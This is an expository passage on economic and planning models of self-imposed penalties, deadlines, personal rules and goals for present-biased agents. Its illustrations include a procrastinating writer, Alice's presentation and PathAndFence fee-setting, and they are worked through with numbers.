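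A person acting alone cannot copy the government's scheme, since a fine that came back to her in full would not deter her. A group could come closer. If ten writers paid their fines into a common pot and divided it equally, regardless of who had worked, each would get back only a tenth of her own fine, plus a tenth of everyone else's. The writer's promise to pay her friend 50 dollars falls between burning the money and sharing it, because the two of them together lose nothing, but she loses the 50 dollars unless she values his gain.

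### A chooser who makes random mistakes

A noisy chooser has no fixed cutoff like the present-biased writer's. Suppose that carrying out the plan has an advantage of 2 over not doing so, and that the noise in her choices is also 2, which means λ = 1/2 in the formula for noisy choice given earlier. With a penalty p, the probability that she follows the plan when she is able to is

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−(2 + p)/2)).

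Suppose also that with probability q something outside her control makes the plan fail and she has to pay anyway. Her expected value is then

V = (1 − q) × [2P − p(1 − P)] − qp.

The following figures are again an illustration.

| Penalty | Follows the plan when able | Expected value if 1% of failures are unavoidable | Expected value if 10% are unavoidable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 73.1% | 1.45 | 1.32 |
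| 4 | 95.3% | 1.66 | 1.14 |
| 10 | 99.8% | 1.85 | 0.77 |
| 20 | 99.998% | 1.78 | −0.20 |

(The percentages in the last two headings are values of q, the share of all occasions on which the plan is bound to fail.)

When q is 1%, an intermediate penalty of about 10.5 is best. Doubling the penalty from 10 to 20 prevents hardly any more mistakes, because few remain, but it doubles what she loses when failure is unavoidable.

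When q is 10%, even a penalty of 4 leaves her worse off than no penalty. She now follows the plan 95% of the time when she can, up from 73%, but she also loses 0.4 on average to failures she could do nothing about, and that outweighs the improvement. No penalty of any size helps her at this q. With this advantage and this much noise, penalties stop being worthwhile once unavoidable failures exceed about 6%.

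Very small penalties do harm even when q is 1%. A penalty of 1 gives an expected value of 1.43, slightly below the 1.45 she gets with no penalty, because she still fails about 19% of the time and now incurs the penalty each time. Someone who tried a small penalty first might therefore conclude that penalties don't work for her, even though a larger one would have worked.

If her friend could identify and excuse unavoidable failures, the term qp would disappear and very large penalties would again be best. Exceptions that he can check, such as a call from the school, are valuable for this reason. Many other good reasons for failing are harder to prove, and he would have to take her word for some of them.

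### Why people seldom buy commitment

Laibson suggests in *Why don't present-biased agents make commitments?* that commitment is scarce because, for many ordinary tasks, binding oneself is not worth the loss of flexibility, even for people who foresee their bias perfectly.

His model concerns a task that takes one period of effort, such as an hour of paperwork. Each day the agent learns what that hour would cost her today, and she either does the task or waits. She loses an amount L for every day that it remains undone. The cost of the hour varies at random from day to day, and no contract can depend on it, because nobody else can check what her time is worth at a given moment. She does the task once the day's cost is no higher than a cutoff c\*, where

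c\* = β(L + V)

and V is the total long-run cost she expects if she is still facing the task tomorrow. At the cutoff, doing the task now feels exactly as costly as waiting one more day. Before any of this begins, she can choose to set a binding deadline that forces her to do the task on the first day. A deadline of this kind works like a penalty so large that she would never choose to pay it.

Laibson sets β at 0.7, a typical estimate, and the average cost of the hour at 20 dollars, a typical wage, with each day's cost falling anywhere between 0 and 40 dollars. In his main example L is 5 dollars a day, roughly what a household earning about 61,000 dollars a year loses by not joining a retirement plan with employer contributions. With these values, the agent prefers not to have the deadline even if it is free.

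Solving the model with these numbers shows why. Without the deadline, she does the task on the first day that its cost falls below about 14.70 dollars, and her expected total cost is 15.97 dollars. An agent without present bias would use a cutoff of 20 dollars and expect to pay 15.00. Present bias therefore costs her only 97 cents, because she puts the task off for an average of 1.7 days when the ideal would be one day. The deadline would stop her from procrastinating, but she would have to do the task on the first day whatever it cost. Her expected cost would then be 20 dollars, about 4 dollars more than without the deadline.

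When the cost of her time varies this much, a free deadline is worthwhile only if each day's delay costs her more than about 10.80 dollars. Above about 37 dollars, the deadline is redundant because she will do the task immediately anyway. If the hour always cost 20 dollars, she would want a free deadline even at a daily loss of 5 dollars, since there would be no cheaper day to wait for.

Partial naivety further weakens demand for commitment. If she believes that her β is 0.85, she wants the deadline only when the daily loss is between about 14.80 and 27 dollars. Laibson finds that if setting up a contract costs 5 dollars, including the nuisance of arranging it, almost all demand disappears, even from sophisticated agents. Demand remains only for tasks whose cost hardly varies and in cases with enormous stakes and enormous variation.

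These figures describe a task that someone can finish in an hour and will probably do within days. We can infer little from them about smoking or saving for retirement, where a person can keep failing for years. Laibson also considers only strict deadlines, whereas a moderate penalty would leave the agent free to wait if the task were especially burdensome that day. Still, the model shows that someone who declines to bind herself may simply have judged correctly that doing so would not benefit her. Some field evidence supports this. In *Who Chooses Commitment?*, Carrera, Royer and colleagues estimate that offering gym commitment contracts made the people who were offered them worse off overall.

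Laibson (2018) adds in a later lecture, *Private Paternalism, the Commitment Puzzle, and Model-Free Equilibrium*, that most of the deadlines and penalties people face come from organisations they join for other reasons. Universities set quizzes and attendance rules, and firms set progress reports and production targets, but neither advertises them. He argues that people choose an employer by how well its past workers have done, so they can benefit from its deadlines without asking for them.

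### Commitment against flexibility

A strict deadline protects a person against temptation but removes her flexibility. In *Commitment vs. Flexibility*, Amador, Werning and Angeletos (2006) study how someone who expects both temptation and new information should restrict her later options, if she can do so in any way she likes. If she expected only temptation, she would do best to leave herself no later choice, and if she expected only new information, she would do best to keep all her options.

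In one model, a person divides her money between spending c now and saving k for later. Just before choosing, she learns θ, which measures how much she needs money now. Her earlier self wants to maximise θU(c) + W(k), where U and W are the values of spending now and later. Her later self, who makes the choice, maximises θU(c) + βW(k), where β < 1 means that she gives less weight to saving. Both selves agree on how much θ should count, but nobody else can observe it. If an outsider could verify θ, she could sign a contract that depends on it and get exactly what her earlier self wants. Because nobody can, her earlier self can only decide which combinations of spending and saving will remain available.

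Amador and colleagues prove that the best arrangement always includes a minimum level of savings. A tempted person whose need is θ behaves like an untempted person whose need is θ/β. Heavy spending might therefore be justified as long as θ/β is a possible need. Once θ/β exceeds every possible need, temptation must account for part of the spending, and there is no reason to allow that part.

In an invented example, β is 0.8, θ is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0.5 and 1.5, and U and W are both logarithmic. When θ is above 1.2, the tempted self spends as though it were above 1.5, which is more than any possible need justifies. The best savings minimum also binds at some lower values of θ. It binds whenever θ is above a cutoff, set where the cutoff divided by β equals the average θ above it. Here the cutoff is 1, and the minimum is 44% of her money. When θ is below 1, she chooses freely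 and saves between 44% and 62%. At the greatest possible need, she would save 35% if left alone and an untempted person would save 40%, so the minimum makes her save somewhat too much. Her earlier self accepts this because the same minimum limits overspending in less extreme cases. The stronger the temptation, the higher the best minimum.

The writer could likewise promise a modest number of pages by Friday instead of fining herself for each evening she skips. She could then decide each evening whether to write based on how she felt, and the promise would affect her choice only in weeks when she had fallen far behind.

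Amador and colleagues also consider burned penalties, which in their model let the person make some choices only if she throws money away. They find that a plain minimum does better as long as high levels of need do not become rare too abruptly, which is a fairly mild condition. With β = 0.8, the density of θ may fall by up to about 6% for each 1% rise in θ. Burning money is never necessary if need can take only two values. With three values it can be worthwhile, for instance when the middle one is rare enough. The person then has an option that suits moderate need but wastes some money, which deters her from choosing it when her need is low. She seldom wastes the money, because moderate need is rare.

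## Penalties over a plan of many steps, compared with removing options

The calculations so far each covered a single choice, such as whether to write tonight. Most plans that people commit to have many steps, and a penalty on one step can also change how attractive the earlier steps seem.

The computer scientists Kleinberg and Oren (2014), in *Time-Inconsistent Planning*, devised a way to study this. They represent a project as a graph, in which points stand for states of progress and arrows for the tasks that lead from one state to the next. Each task has a cost in effort, and the agent receives a reward r when she reaches the last state. If she is at state v, she picks the next state w that makes

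c(v, w) + βd(w)

as small as possible. Here c(v, w) is the cost of the task that leads from v to w, and d(w) is the cost of the cheapest way to finish from w. She therefore counts the next task in full and everything after it at β. She goes ahead only if this perceived cost is at most βr, because the reward also lies in the future. Otherwise she quits. After each task, she does the sum again. She is naive, so she assumes that from w onwards she will take the cheapest route.

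Kleinberg and Oren start from a story by the economist George Akerlof, who put off posting a parcel day after day for months. The damage from such delays can grow exponentially with the number of steps, even if each delay looks harmless. Suppose β is 0.5 and a job costs 1 today, with the cost rising 90% a day. Doing it tomorrow always looks slightly better than doing it today, since 0.5 × 1.9 = 0.95, and after ten days of waiting the job costs 613. Kleinberg and Oren also prove that any project in which present bias does exponential damage must contain a long series of such chances to postpone.

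### A student who postpones her presentation

Albers and Kraft (2017) use the model to study penalties in *On the Value of Penalties in Time-Inconsistent Planning*. In their example, a student named Alice can pass a course either by handing in homework every week, which takes 1 unit of effort each time, or by giving a single presentation, which takes 3. After presenting, she owes no more homework. Her β is 1/3.

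Suppose the course lasts ten weeks. In the first week, presenting looks like 3 units of effort, while homework looks like 1 + 3/3 = 2, because she expects to present the week after. She hands in the homework, and a week later she reasons the same way. Towards the end, homework looks even better because little of it remains. She never presents, and spends 10 units of effort on a course she could have passed with 3.

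Now suppose she has promised to pay a friend a fee if she hands in homework in the first week. Homework then looks like 2 plus the fee, so any fee above 1 makes presenting look better. Whether she presents depends on the reward. If passing is worth 9 to her, she values it at 3 when she chooses, which just covers the presentation. If it is worth 6, she values it at 2. With the fee in place, that covers neither option, so she quits.

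| Value of passing | Fee in the first week | What Alice does | Her result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | None | Ten homeworks | −1 |
| 9 | 0.5 for homework | Pays, then ten homeworks | −1.5 |
| 9 | Just above 1 for homework | Presents | 6 |
| 6 | None | Ten homeworks | −4 |
| 6 | Just above 1 for homework | Quits | 0 |
| 6 | Just above 1 for anything except presenting | Presents | 3 |

(The result is the value of passing, if she passes, minus her effort and any fee she pays.)

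When passing is worth 6, the fee on homework does help her, but only because quitting is better than doing ten homeworks. The last row shows a fee that helps her more. In Albers and Kraft's model, fees attach only to tasks, so quitting is always free. If Alice instead owes the fee of just over 1 unless she presents, she also owes it if she quits. Presenting looks to her like a cost of 3 for a benefit of 2, a net loss of 1, which is now the least bad option. A person who sets her own penalty should therefore attach it to failing to do what she planned rather than to a particular temptation, because otherwise she may abandon the plan in a way the penalty doesn't cover.

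If the fee for failing the course were due only at the end, it would have to be 3, because she would discount it. That fee would have the same effect on quitting as raising the value of passing from 6 to 9. She would still need the separate fee on homework, because a larger reward gives a naive agent a reason to continue but doesn't change which route looks easiest.

### Removing options

Kleinberg and Oren studied prohibitions, which remove tasks or states from the graph. In one of their examples, a student with β = 0.5 must complete two projects during a three-week course worth 16 to her. A week takes 1 unit of effort with no project, 4 with one and 9 with both. She puts off both projects until the last week, when they would take 9 units of effort. Because β halves the value she places on later rewards, the course is then worth only 8 to her, and she drops out. If the teacher requires the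 first project by the end of week two, this removes the state in which two weeks have passed and she has done neither project, and she finishes the course.

A small penalty would have the same effect. In week two, doing one project looks like 4 + 4/2 = 6 and doing none looks like 1 + 9/2 = 5.5. A fee of just over 0.5 for missing the deadline is therefore enough to make her do one, and she never pays it.

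Removing too many options can keep a present-biased agent from starting. *How to guide a present-biased agent through prescribed tasks?* (Belova, Dementiev and colleagues, 2024) describes a doctoral student with β = 1/3, who counts future effort and rewards at a third of their value. Her degree is worth 24, so she counts it as 8. Her supervisor wants her to take a route whose tasks require 6, 1 and 6 units of effort. If he leaves her only that route, she counts the effort as 6 + 7/3, or about 8.3, and never starts. If he also leaves a route requiring 6, 2, 2 and 2, she counts its effort as exactly 8 and begins. After the first task, the supervisor's route looks better and she switches to it, though he still has to remove one later distraction.

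Penalties can achieve anything that prohibitions can. Albers and Kraft show this by adding r + 1 to the cost of each task that a designer would otherwise remove. This added cost exceeds the agent's reward even when she discounts both, so she acts as if the task did not exist.

### Why penalties can need less reward

Albers and Kraft compare the two methods by the smallest reward that gets the agent to the end. They prove that prohibitions may need up to 1/β times the reward that penalties need. To see why this is the upper limit, let D be the lowest cost of any complete route. If the designer removes every other route, the remaining cost never looks larger than D to the agent, so a reward of D/β is always enough. With penalties, the project's cost looks like at least βD at the start, so the reward must be at least D.

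The proof that the gap can be this large uses a project with many tiny tasks and a shortcut available at every point. An invented example fits the proof's graph if β is 1/3. A clerk has to enter 2,700 records by hand, which takes 18 hours at 24 seconds each. At any point she can stop typing and spend three hours writing a program that finishes the job. She gets nothing until the job is done.

With no penalties, she immediately decides to write the program, because three hours of work in the near future look like one. When she sits down to write it, the work looks like three hours, and she quits unless the reward is worth nine hours to her. Forbidding the program does not lower the reward she needs, because the typing then looks too long.

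Now suppose switching to the program carries a penalty worth six minutes of effort. Switching after the next record always looks slightly better to her than switching now, because she discounts a penalty that is one step away. So she keeps putting off the switch until she has entered all 2,700 records. A reward worth 3.3 hours is enough to keep her going.

The penalty cuts the necessary reward by almost two-thirds, but the clerk works 18 hours for something worth 3.3. The result measures efficiency by the reward a designer must offer, and the reward can be smaller here because the penalty gets a naive agent to procrastinate her way through the longer route. Kleinberg and Oren noticed something similar with prohibitions, and remarked that leaving in an option the agent will never use can amount to deception, though the deception is sometimes benign. A person who wants to bind herself should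 also care about her own effort, so the factor of 1/β alone is not a reason for her to prefer penalties.

### Building a fence of penalties along a path

If the designer already knows which route the agent should take, a simple procedure that Albers and Kraft call PathAndFence finds the penalties. It starts at the last choice on the route and works backwards. At each state, it compares how the next task on the route looks to the agent with how each departure looks. If a departure looks at least as good, the procedure adds a fee just large enough to make it look slightly worse.

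Another example of theirs, from *The Price of Uncertainty in Present-Biased Planning* (Albers and Kraft, 2017), shows the steps. A runner has two weeks to train for a race. A light week costs 1. A hard week costs 3 if it is the first and 9 if it is the second. The race then costs 13 after two light weeks, 1 after two hard weeks and 16 after a mixture. Two hard weeks are best, with a total of 13 against 15 for two light ones. Setting β at 0.49, the procedure runs as follows:

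- **Week two, after a hard first week.** Another hard week looks like 9 + 0.49 × 1 = 9.49. A light one looks like 1 + 0.49 × 16 = 8.84. The fee for switching must be just over 0.65.
- **Week one.** Training hard looks like 3 + 0.49 × 10 = 7.90. Training lightly looks like 1 + 0.49 × 14 = 7.86. The fee for training lightly must be just over 0.04.

The order matters because a fee in week two can change how the runner evaluates week one, if the runner's plan in week one uses the option that carries the fee. The procedure works backwards, so when it sets the fees for one week, all later fees are already fixed. A fee in week one has no effect on week two, so the later fees don't need correcting afterwards.

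With these fees the runner trains hard in both weeks, provided the race is worth at least about 19.4 to her, and she pays nothing. The agent never pays under PathAndFence, because it puts fees only on steps that leave the planned route, and she never takes them. Albers and Kraft prove that if any set of penalties gets her to follow a route for a reward r, PathAndFence's fees can do so for a reward as close to r as one likes. The fees can't always match r exactly. Alice, for example, needs a fee above 1, and there is no smallest number above 1.

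Finding the right route is harder. Albers and Kraft prove that deciding whether any set of penalties gets the agent to the end for a given reward is NP-hard, so no known method solves every case quickly. Even getting within 8% of the smallest possible reward is NP-hard. Their fast method never needs more than twice that minimum. It compares routes by their most daunting task, judged by how each task looks to the agent when she reaches it, and picks the route where that task is least daunting. Any reward that works must be enough to get her through a task at least that daunting. The method then puts prohibitive fees on most tasks off the route, and moderate ones where the easiest way to finish leaves the route. These fees at most double how daunting any task on the route looks, so twice the minimum reward is enough. Unlike with PathAndFence, the agent may sometimes take a detour and pay a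 fee.

Prohibitions are much harder to plan. Albers and Kraft had shown earlier that no fast method can guarantee a reward within a factor of √n/3 of the minimum, where n is the number of states, unless every NP problem has a fast solution. For a project with 900 states, that is a factor of ten. *Structural Approach to Guiding a Present-Biased Agent* (Belova, Dementiev and colleagues, 2026) considers a supervisor who wants the agent to complete certain tasks and may add or remove options. Finding the fewest changes that work is NP-hard even when the graph is almost as simple as a tree.

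These are worst cases. Someone planning a thesis or a training schedule has few enough routes to check them all, using PathAndFence to compute the fees for each one.

### Agents who foresee their own bias

The results above all concern naive agents. *Planning Problems for Sophisticated Agents with Present Bias* (Kleinberg, Oren and Raghavan, 2016) studies sophisticated agents in the same graphs. A sophisticated agent never starts a project that she will later abandon. If she has to finish, her total effort is at most 1/β times the minimum, whereas a naive agent's wasted effort can grow exponentially.

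Foresight helps a sophisticated Alice but does not stop her from delaying. If passing is worth 9, she realises that she cannot count on presenting next week. She still hands in two or three homeworks, depending on how she breaks a tie, and then presents, for a total effort of 5 or 6. If passing is worth 6, she foresees that she would drop out, so she does not enrol. When passing is worth 9, she still has a reason to arrange a penalty, because before the course starts she would like to present in week one. A fee of just over 2/3 on the first homework is enough, compared with just over 1 for the naive Alice.

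Penalties lose the advantage they had in the clerk's story when the agent is sophisticated. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that if such an agent will follow a route as part of a larger project, she will also follow it for the same reward when it is the only route left. She had no false hope about the other options, so she loses nothing when they are removed. The same reasoning covers penalties, since they can only add to the costs she expects. Removing everything except one well-chosen route therefore requires no more reward than the best set of penalties, and Kleinberg and colleagues give a fast method for finding that route. Reasons to prefer a penalty must then come from outside this model, mainly from the uncertain costs discussed earlier.

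Raising the stakes can also backfire for a sophisticated agent. In one of their examples, β is 0.5 and the first stage of a project costs 3, after which she can finish at once for 3 or wait and finish for 5. If the reward is 9, she knows she would quit after waiting, because finishing would cost 5 and she would value the reward at only 4.5. So she will not wait, the whole project seems to cost 3 + 3/2 = 4.5, and she starts. If the reward is 10, she would finish after waiting, so she will wait. The project now seems to cost 3 + 5/2 = 5.5, but she values the reward at only 5, so she does not start. If the reward is 11, she does start.

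Suppose the reward is 9 and she adds a penalty of 1, due at the end, for not finishing. This affects her choices just as raising the reward to 10 would, so she stays at home and pays. The risk of quitting had kept her from waiting, and the penalty removed that risk. A fee of just over 0.5 on waiting would have been safe, because it applies directly to the choice that goes wrong.

The penalty for quitting may also be internal. *Planning with Multiple Biases* (Kleinberg, Oren and Raghavan, 2017) combines present bias with sunk-cost bias, the reluctance to abandon something one has already paid for. It models sunk-cost bias as a felt loss on quitting, equal to a fixed fraction of the cost so far. In one example, a yoga class is worth 19 to someone and takes 10 units of effort. A basic gym membership costs 1 now and 2 at the class, while a deluxe one costs 4 now and nothing later. With β = 0.5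 and a fraction of one half, she would skip the class if she had the basic membership but attend if she had the deluxe one. If she foresees both biases, she therefore buys the deluxe, even though it costs 1 more in total. A sophisticated person with present bias alone buys neither, because she knows she would not attend.

Few people know their own bias exactly. Kleinberg and colleagues (2016) find that overestimating it is much safer than underestimating it. An agent who underestimates her bias can do as badly as a fully naive one. If she overestimates it, her effort is at most 1/β′ times the minimum, where β′ is the value of β she believes she has.

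### Unknown bias, ties and mistakes

PathAndFence requires β as an input, and a small error in it can matter. Suppose the runner from before faces no fees and the race is worth 27 to her. With β = 0.49, she trains lightly for two weeks and runs. She is less biased with β = 0.51 but does worse, because she trains hard in the first week, switches to light training in the second, and then finds the race too daunting and quits.

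Here, charging 0.05 for a light first week and 0.66 for switching makes both runners train hard throughout. Albers and Kraft prove that if a designer knows only that β lies in some range, a single set of penalties can always work for every value in it, with at most twice the reward that the hardest single value would need. If β can change from one step to the next, that factor of two rises to 1 plus the ratio of the largest β to the smallest, which is 3 for a person whose β moves between 0.4 and 0.8.

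The model also assumes that the agent knows every cost in advance and always takes the option that looks best, however slightly. Dementiev, Fomin and Ignatiev (2021), in *Inconsistent Planning*, study what happens when options look equally good. They prove that the final cost can vary exponentially depending on how the agent breaks ties, and propose that the agent choose at random. In their example, a reviewer with β = 0.5 can write his reviews on Monday in six hours, or waste three hours and write them the next day. Both options look to him like six hours of work, since 3 + 6/2 = 6. If he tosses a coin each day until Friday's deadline, he spends 8.8 hours on average. Any fee for waiting, even a tiny one, would lead him to write the reviews on Monday and save him 2.8 hours on average.

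A fee that barely makes the intended option look best is too small for an agent who makes mistakes. Suppose Alice chooses according to the earlier formula for noisy choice, with λ = 1. If passing is worth 9 and the fee on homework is 1.01, then presenting, handing in homework and quitting all look almost equally good in the first week, and she presents only about a third of the time. If she owes a fee of 4 for anything except presenting, she presents about 94% of the time. But she pays the 4 whenever she doesn't present, and under PathAndFence she would never have had to pay it.

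## What stops the later self from cancelling or dodging the penalty

The calculations so far assume that the agent incurs the penalty if she fails. But someone who can impose a penalty on herself can usually lift it, and she will want to do so just when it would affect her choice. On Wednesday the writer can ring her friend and ask him to forget about the 50 dollars. If she knows he will agree, the promise gives her no reason to write.

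Suppose that getting out of a penalty p costs her k in trouble or embarrassment. She will choose whichever is cheaper, so the arrangement influences her only as much as a penalty of

min(p, k)

would. In the earlier example, a writing session cost 6 in effort and brought a later benefit of 10, β was 0.5, and an immediate penalty of 1 was just enough to make her work. If the phone call costs her only 0.3 in embarrassment, she makes the call and skips the session. She would do the same if the penalty were 1,000. A higher penalty therefore helps only until it reaches the cost of escaping it.

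### A power to lower utilities but never raise them

In *Blackmail, promises and self-punishment*, Pruss (2015) describes an agent, Patrick, who has no way to escape his penalties. Patrick pays a blackmailer, John, because refusing would leave him worse off. John predicts Patrick's behaviour well and would not have risked the threat if he had expected a refusal. Patrick could adopt a policy of never paying, but once the threat arrives he does better to drop the policy, so it doesn't deter John.

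Pruss then supposes that the agent can lower his utility for any outcome by any amount, but can never raise it. Lowering an outcome's utility amounts to committing to avoid it, or to building a robot that will zap him if it happens. Lowering all his utilities equally would be stupid, since it would leave his choices unchanged and make him worse off whatever he did, but lowering them only for outcomes in which he gives in to blackmail can be worthwhile.

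The commitment lasts because, by the no-gain argument, an agent who is about to choose never benefits from lowering his own utilities further. Suppose Patrick would lose 100 by paying and 500 by refusing. He attaches a penalty of 450 to paying, so he would now lose 550 by paying and would refuse. If John foresees this, he makes no threat and Patrick loses nothing. If John threatens him anyway, Patrick could get himself to pay by attaching a new penalty of more than 50 to refusing, but he would then lose 550 instead of 500. Only raising the value of paying would help him, and he can't do that. The commitment is still risky, because if John misjudges him and makes the threat, Patrick loses 500 instead of 100.

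The same reasoning applies to the present-biased writer. With an immediate penalty of 1.5 for skipping, working looks worth −1 to her that evening and skipping −1.5. She would skip and get 0 if she could cancel the penalty, but if she can only add penalties, working is still her best option.

Pruss's model has penalties for failure but no bonuses for success. A bonus of 50 for finishing would affect the writer's choice as much as a penalty of 50 for not finishing, since both widen the gap between the two options by 50. But Pruss points out that if keeping a commitment raised our utility, we would have a reason to promise all sorts of things that we would do anyway, like eating breakfast. With only penalties, the writer gains nothing by promising to do what she would do anyway. If she buys herself treats as a bonus, she may also take them whether or not she has finished. A deposit that she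 gets back on success is a penalty, even though it may feel like a bonus, because the money was hers to begin with.

In a comment on the post, Heath White observes that people feel worse about breaking commitments than they feel good about keeping them. Pruss's argument gives a reason to welcome this asymmetry, which some people regret. Pruss replies that he wasn't relying on feelings, since he thinks failing to fulfil a commitment is itself a loss of wellbeing. That may be so, but the loss is unlikely to get the writer to her desk if she neither feels it nor thinks about it.

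No real agent seems fully able to impose a penalty on herself that she can't later remove. Someone who can build a robot to enforce a penalty can usually unplug it, and software that can edit its own objective can normally undo the edit. This ability would also be dangerous for an agent who makes mistakes, because every penalty she set in a bad mood or on false information would be permanent. People therefore have to rely on penalties that are harder to remove than to impose.

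### Contracts and guilt

The obvious way to make a penalty hard to remove is to give someone else control of it. In a footnote, Verbeek mentions that Ulysses could leave a large sum with a friend, who may keep it if Ulysses goes into the bar. This is safer than a promise to pay because the friend already has the money. He also profits from the penalty, so he is less likely to forgive it. If they had agreed to burn the money instead, neither would gain anything by burning it after Ulysses had failed, so both would be inclined to call it off. However, a friend who profits from the penalty might also be tempted to encourage Ulysses to drink.

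The website stickK formalises this arrangement by having the user name a person who both checks the result and enforces the penalty.

Homer's Odysseus went further by telling his companions both to tie him to the mast and to resist his later attempts to get free, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts. In effect, he ordered them to disregard his later orders. That works when the crew can be sure that anything he says within earshot of the Sirens is caused by their singing. But if he had shouted that the ship was heading for a rock, they could all have drowned because the crew had been told to ignore him.

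A notice period can prevent many of the same cancellations without an obstinate friend. The encyclopedia describes a workplace savings plan that a person can leave only by giving a month's notice. Suppose the writer had to give the same notice to cancel her sessions. She would love to skip tonight's session, but giving notice tonight only excuses her from sessions at least a month away. To her, each of those now seems to require 0.5 × 6 = 3 in effort for 0.5 × 10 = 5 in benefit, so she has no wish to cancel them. The same is true whenever she considers giving notice, so present bias never makes her want to cancel. A waiting period is less useful against a mistaken belief that lasts longer than the wait.

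People can also escape an outside enforcer by leaving the scheme. In an online experiment on working towards self-set goals, Nafziger and Koch added an externally enforced daily minimum of work to help participants get started. Average performance fell because many participants dropped out.

The later self cannot escape guilt by going somewhere else. The encyclopedia suggests that someone who hates breaking promises may be able to solve her savings problem just by promising a concerned friend that she will save. She cannot turn the guilt off at will, but she can often argue her way out of it, because people rarely feel guilty about a failure when they think they have a good excuse.

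She may also give a small act a larger meaning, which the philosopher Robert Nozick called symbolic utility. A second helping makes almost no difference to a person's weight, but she may refuse it if it has come to stand for overeating in general. A symbol like this seems easy to discard when she is hungry, but it is harder to dismiss if the second helping is real evidence about what she will do in the future.

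### Personal rules, and what a lapse reveals

A personal rule is a promise to oneself, such as writing five pages a day, that nobody else enforces. In *Willpower and Personal Rules*, Bénabou and Tirole (2004) propose that people keep such rules because they don't know how strong their own will is and infer it from what they have done. A lapse then suggests that their will is weak, and the fear of finding this out acts as the penalty.

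The theory depends on imperfect memory. During a difficult afternoon, the writer feels exactly how strong the urge to stop is. A week later she can't recall the urge accurately, but she may remember whether she stopped. If she could remember her past feelings perfectly, she would learn nothing new from her past actions.

Suppose she has two Saturdays on which she might write, and the numbers are as follows (they are invented, but they fit the model):

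- If she doesn't start, the day is worth 40 to her. Because this pleasure is immediate, it looks like 50 in the morning.
- If she starts and gives up in the afternoon, the day is worth 45.
- If she starts and keeps going, she gets 85 later but must put in 30 of effort, for a total of 55.
- Under the strain of the afternoon, her β is either 0.8 (strong-willed) or 0.72 (weak-willed).

A strong-willed writer always keeps going, because the later gain is 85 − 45 = 40 and the effort feels to her like 30/0.8 = 37.5. To a weak-willed writer the effort feels like 30/0.72, or about 41.7, so she would give up if only that afternoon mattered. But she will start on the second Saturday only if she thinks there is at least an even chance that she is strong-willed. If she gives up on the first Saturday and remembers it, she won't start on the second, and will get 40 instead of 45. The risk of losing that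 5 is enough to offset the gap of 1.7 and keep her going on the first Saturday if she has at least a one-in-three chance of remembering a lapse. On the second Saturday the weak-willed writer gives up, because she no longer has a reputation to protect.

How often the weak-willed writer keeps going on the first Saturday depends on her initial confidence that she is strong-willed. If she thinks the chance is at least 50%, she always keeps going. If she starts at 40%, this can't happen, because she would succeed whether she was strong-willed or not, so success would teach her nothing and she would still be too doubtful to start again. Provided that she remembers every lapse, she keeps going two times out of three, which makes success just informative enough to raise her confidence to 50%.

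Bénabou and Tirole cite an experiment by Kirby and Guastello that supports part of this account. Each participant was offered pairs of rewards for which they preferred the smaller amount today to a larger one in six days, but preferred the larger one when both were further off. Telling participants that they would face the same choice four more times, at ten-day intervals, and could choose differently each time was enough to lead 33% of them to wait for the larger reward. When the researchers also suggested that the present choice was the best indication of later ones, 46% waited, though the sample was too small to show that the suggestion made a difference. Either way, most participants still took the money immediately. A binding choice was much more effective than a precedent. When other participants had to choose a whole series of rewards at once, 84% switched to the larger ones.

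A personal rule fails when lapses are easy to forget or excuse. In Bénabou and Tirole's model, a person can keep a rule that exempts hard days, such as sick days, if she can tell afterwards which days were hard. If she can always find a plausible excuse, the rule fails. Weak-willed people then give in on easy days too, while strong-willed people may work even when it isn't worth it, because any rest might look like weakness. Bénabou and Tirole use this to explain misers, workaholics and anorexics, whose self-restraint does them more harm than good. They also note the psychological finding that one breach of a zero-tolerance rule can end the whole effort.

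Outside penalties can weaken personal rules. If the writer finishes her draft under threat of losing 50 dollars, she learns little about her own willpower and may be no more willing to attempt the next draft unaided. In the model, early outside control on balance helps people with very little self-confidence and makes no difference to the very confident. It harms those in between, who would have gained confidence by resisting temptation on their own.

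### Goals that make falling short feel like a loss

A goal can also act as a penalty if missing it hurts. Koch and Nafziger (2008), in *Self-Regulation through Goal Setting*, treat a goal as a reference point, so results above it feel like gains and results below it feel like losses. If the outcome is y and the goal is a, the agent feels a gain of y − a when she exceeds the goal and a loss of μ(a − y) when she falls short, where μ is greater than 1 because losses hurt more than equal gains please.

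In a simplified version with invented numbers, the writer produces either ten pages or none. Her chance of producing ten is 90% if she works hard and 10% if she slacks. Ten pages are worth 10 to her apart from any feelings about goals, and the effort of hard work subtracts 9. With a goal of zero, success also brings 10 in pleasure from exceeding the goal, so it is worth 20 more than failure. Hard work then adds 0.8 × 20 = 16 to her expected value before subtracting effort, so she plans to work. If β is 0.5, she counts this as only 8 when the time comes, and slacks. With μ at 2, a goal of 2.5 pages makes failure hurt by 5 and reduces the pleasure of success by 2.5. Success is then worth 22.5 more than failure, which is just enough to make her work.

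Koch and Nafziger call goals painful because a higher goal makes any given result feel worse. On Monday, she expects a value of 6.25 from a goal of 2.5 pages, compared with 2 if she sets no goal and slacks. If β is 0.45, she needs a goal of 5 pages, and the expected value falls to 3.5. If β is 0.4, she needs a goal of about 8 pages, which would leave her with almost nothing, so she does better to set no goal. People with a severe bias may therefore set no goals even though they fully understand their problem. Telling herself to do her best would avoid the pain but wouldn't stop her from slacking, because her later self would decide that slacking was best.

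All this assumes that the later self accepts the goal she inherits. Suvorov and van de Ven (2008), in *Goal Setting as a Self-Regulation Mechanism*, make the goal self-sustaining and describe it as an entirely internal commitment device. Hsiaw (2014), in *Goal-Setting and Self-Control*, considers a goal that is only partly self-sustaining. Her agent holds something whose value fluctuates, such as an education or a nest egg, and must decide when to cash it in. A present-biased agent does this too early. A goal can make her wait, even if losses feel no worse than equal gains, but it must be "sticky", because if she could choose a new goal when she cashes in, she would pick the lowest one possible so that any result felt like a success.

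Suppose that cashing in costs 100, the ideal is to wait until the value reaches 200, and present bias makes her stop at 150. Putting numbers into Hsiaw's formula gives the following:

| How much she cares about her goal, relative to the result itself | Chance that she judges herself by the inherited goal | Value at which she stops |
|---|---|---|
| Not at all | – | 150 |
| Half as much | 100% | 200 |
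| Equally | 100% | 300 |
| Half as much | 80% | 167 |
| Half as much | 50% | 133 |

(These figures assume values of 2 and 3 for the two parameters that describe how patient and present-biased agents value waiting.)

If she sticks to the inherited goal less than two-thirds of the time, caring about goals makes her stop even earlier than she would without one, because she wants to enjoy beating the easy goal sooner. Caring too much about a firm goal is also harmful because it makes her wait far too long.

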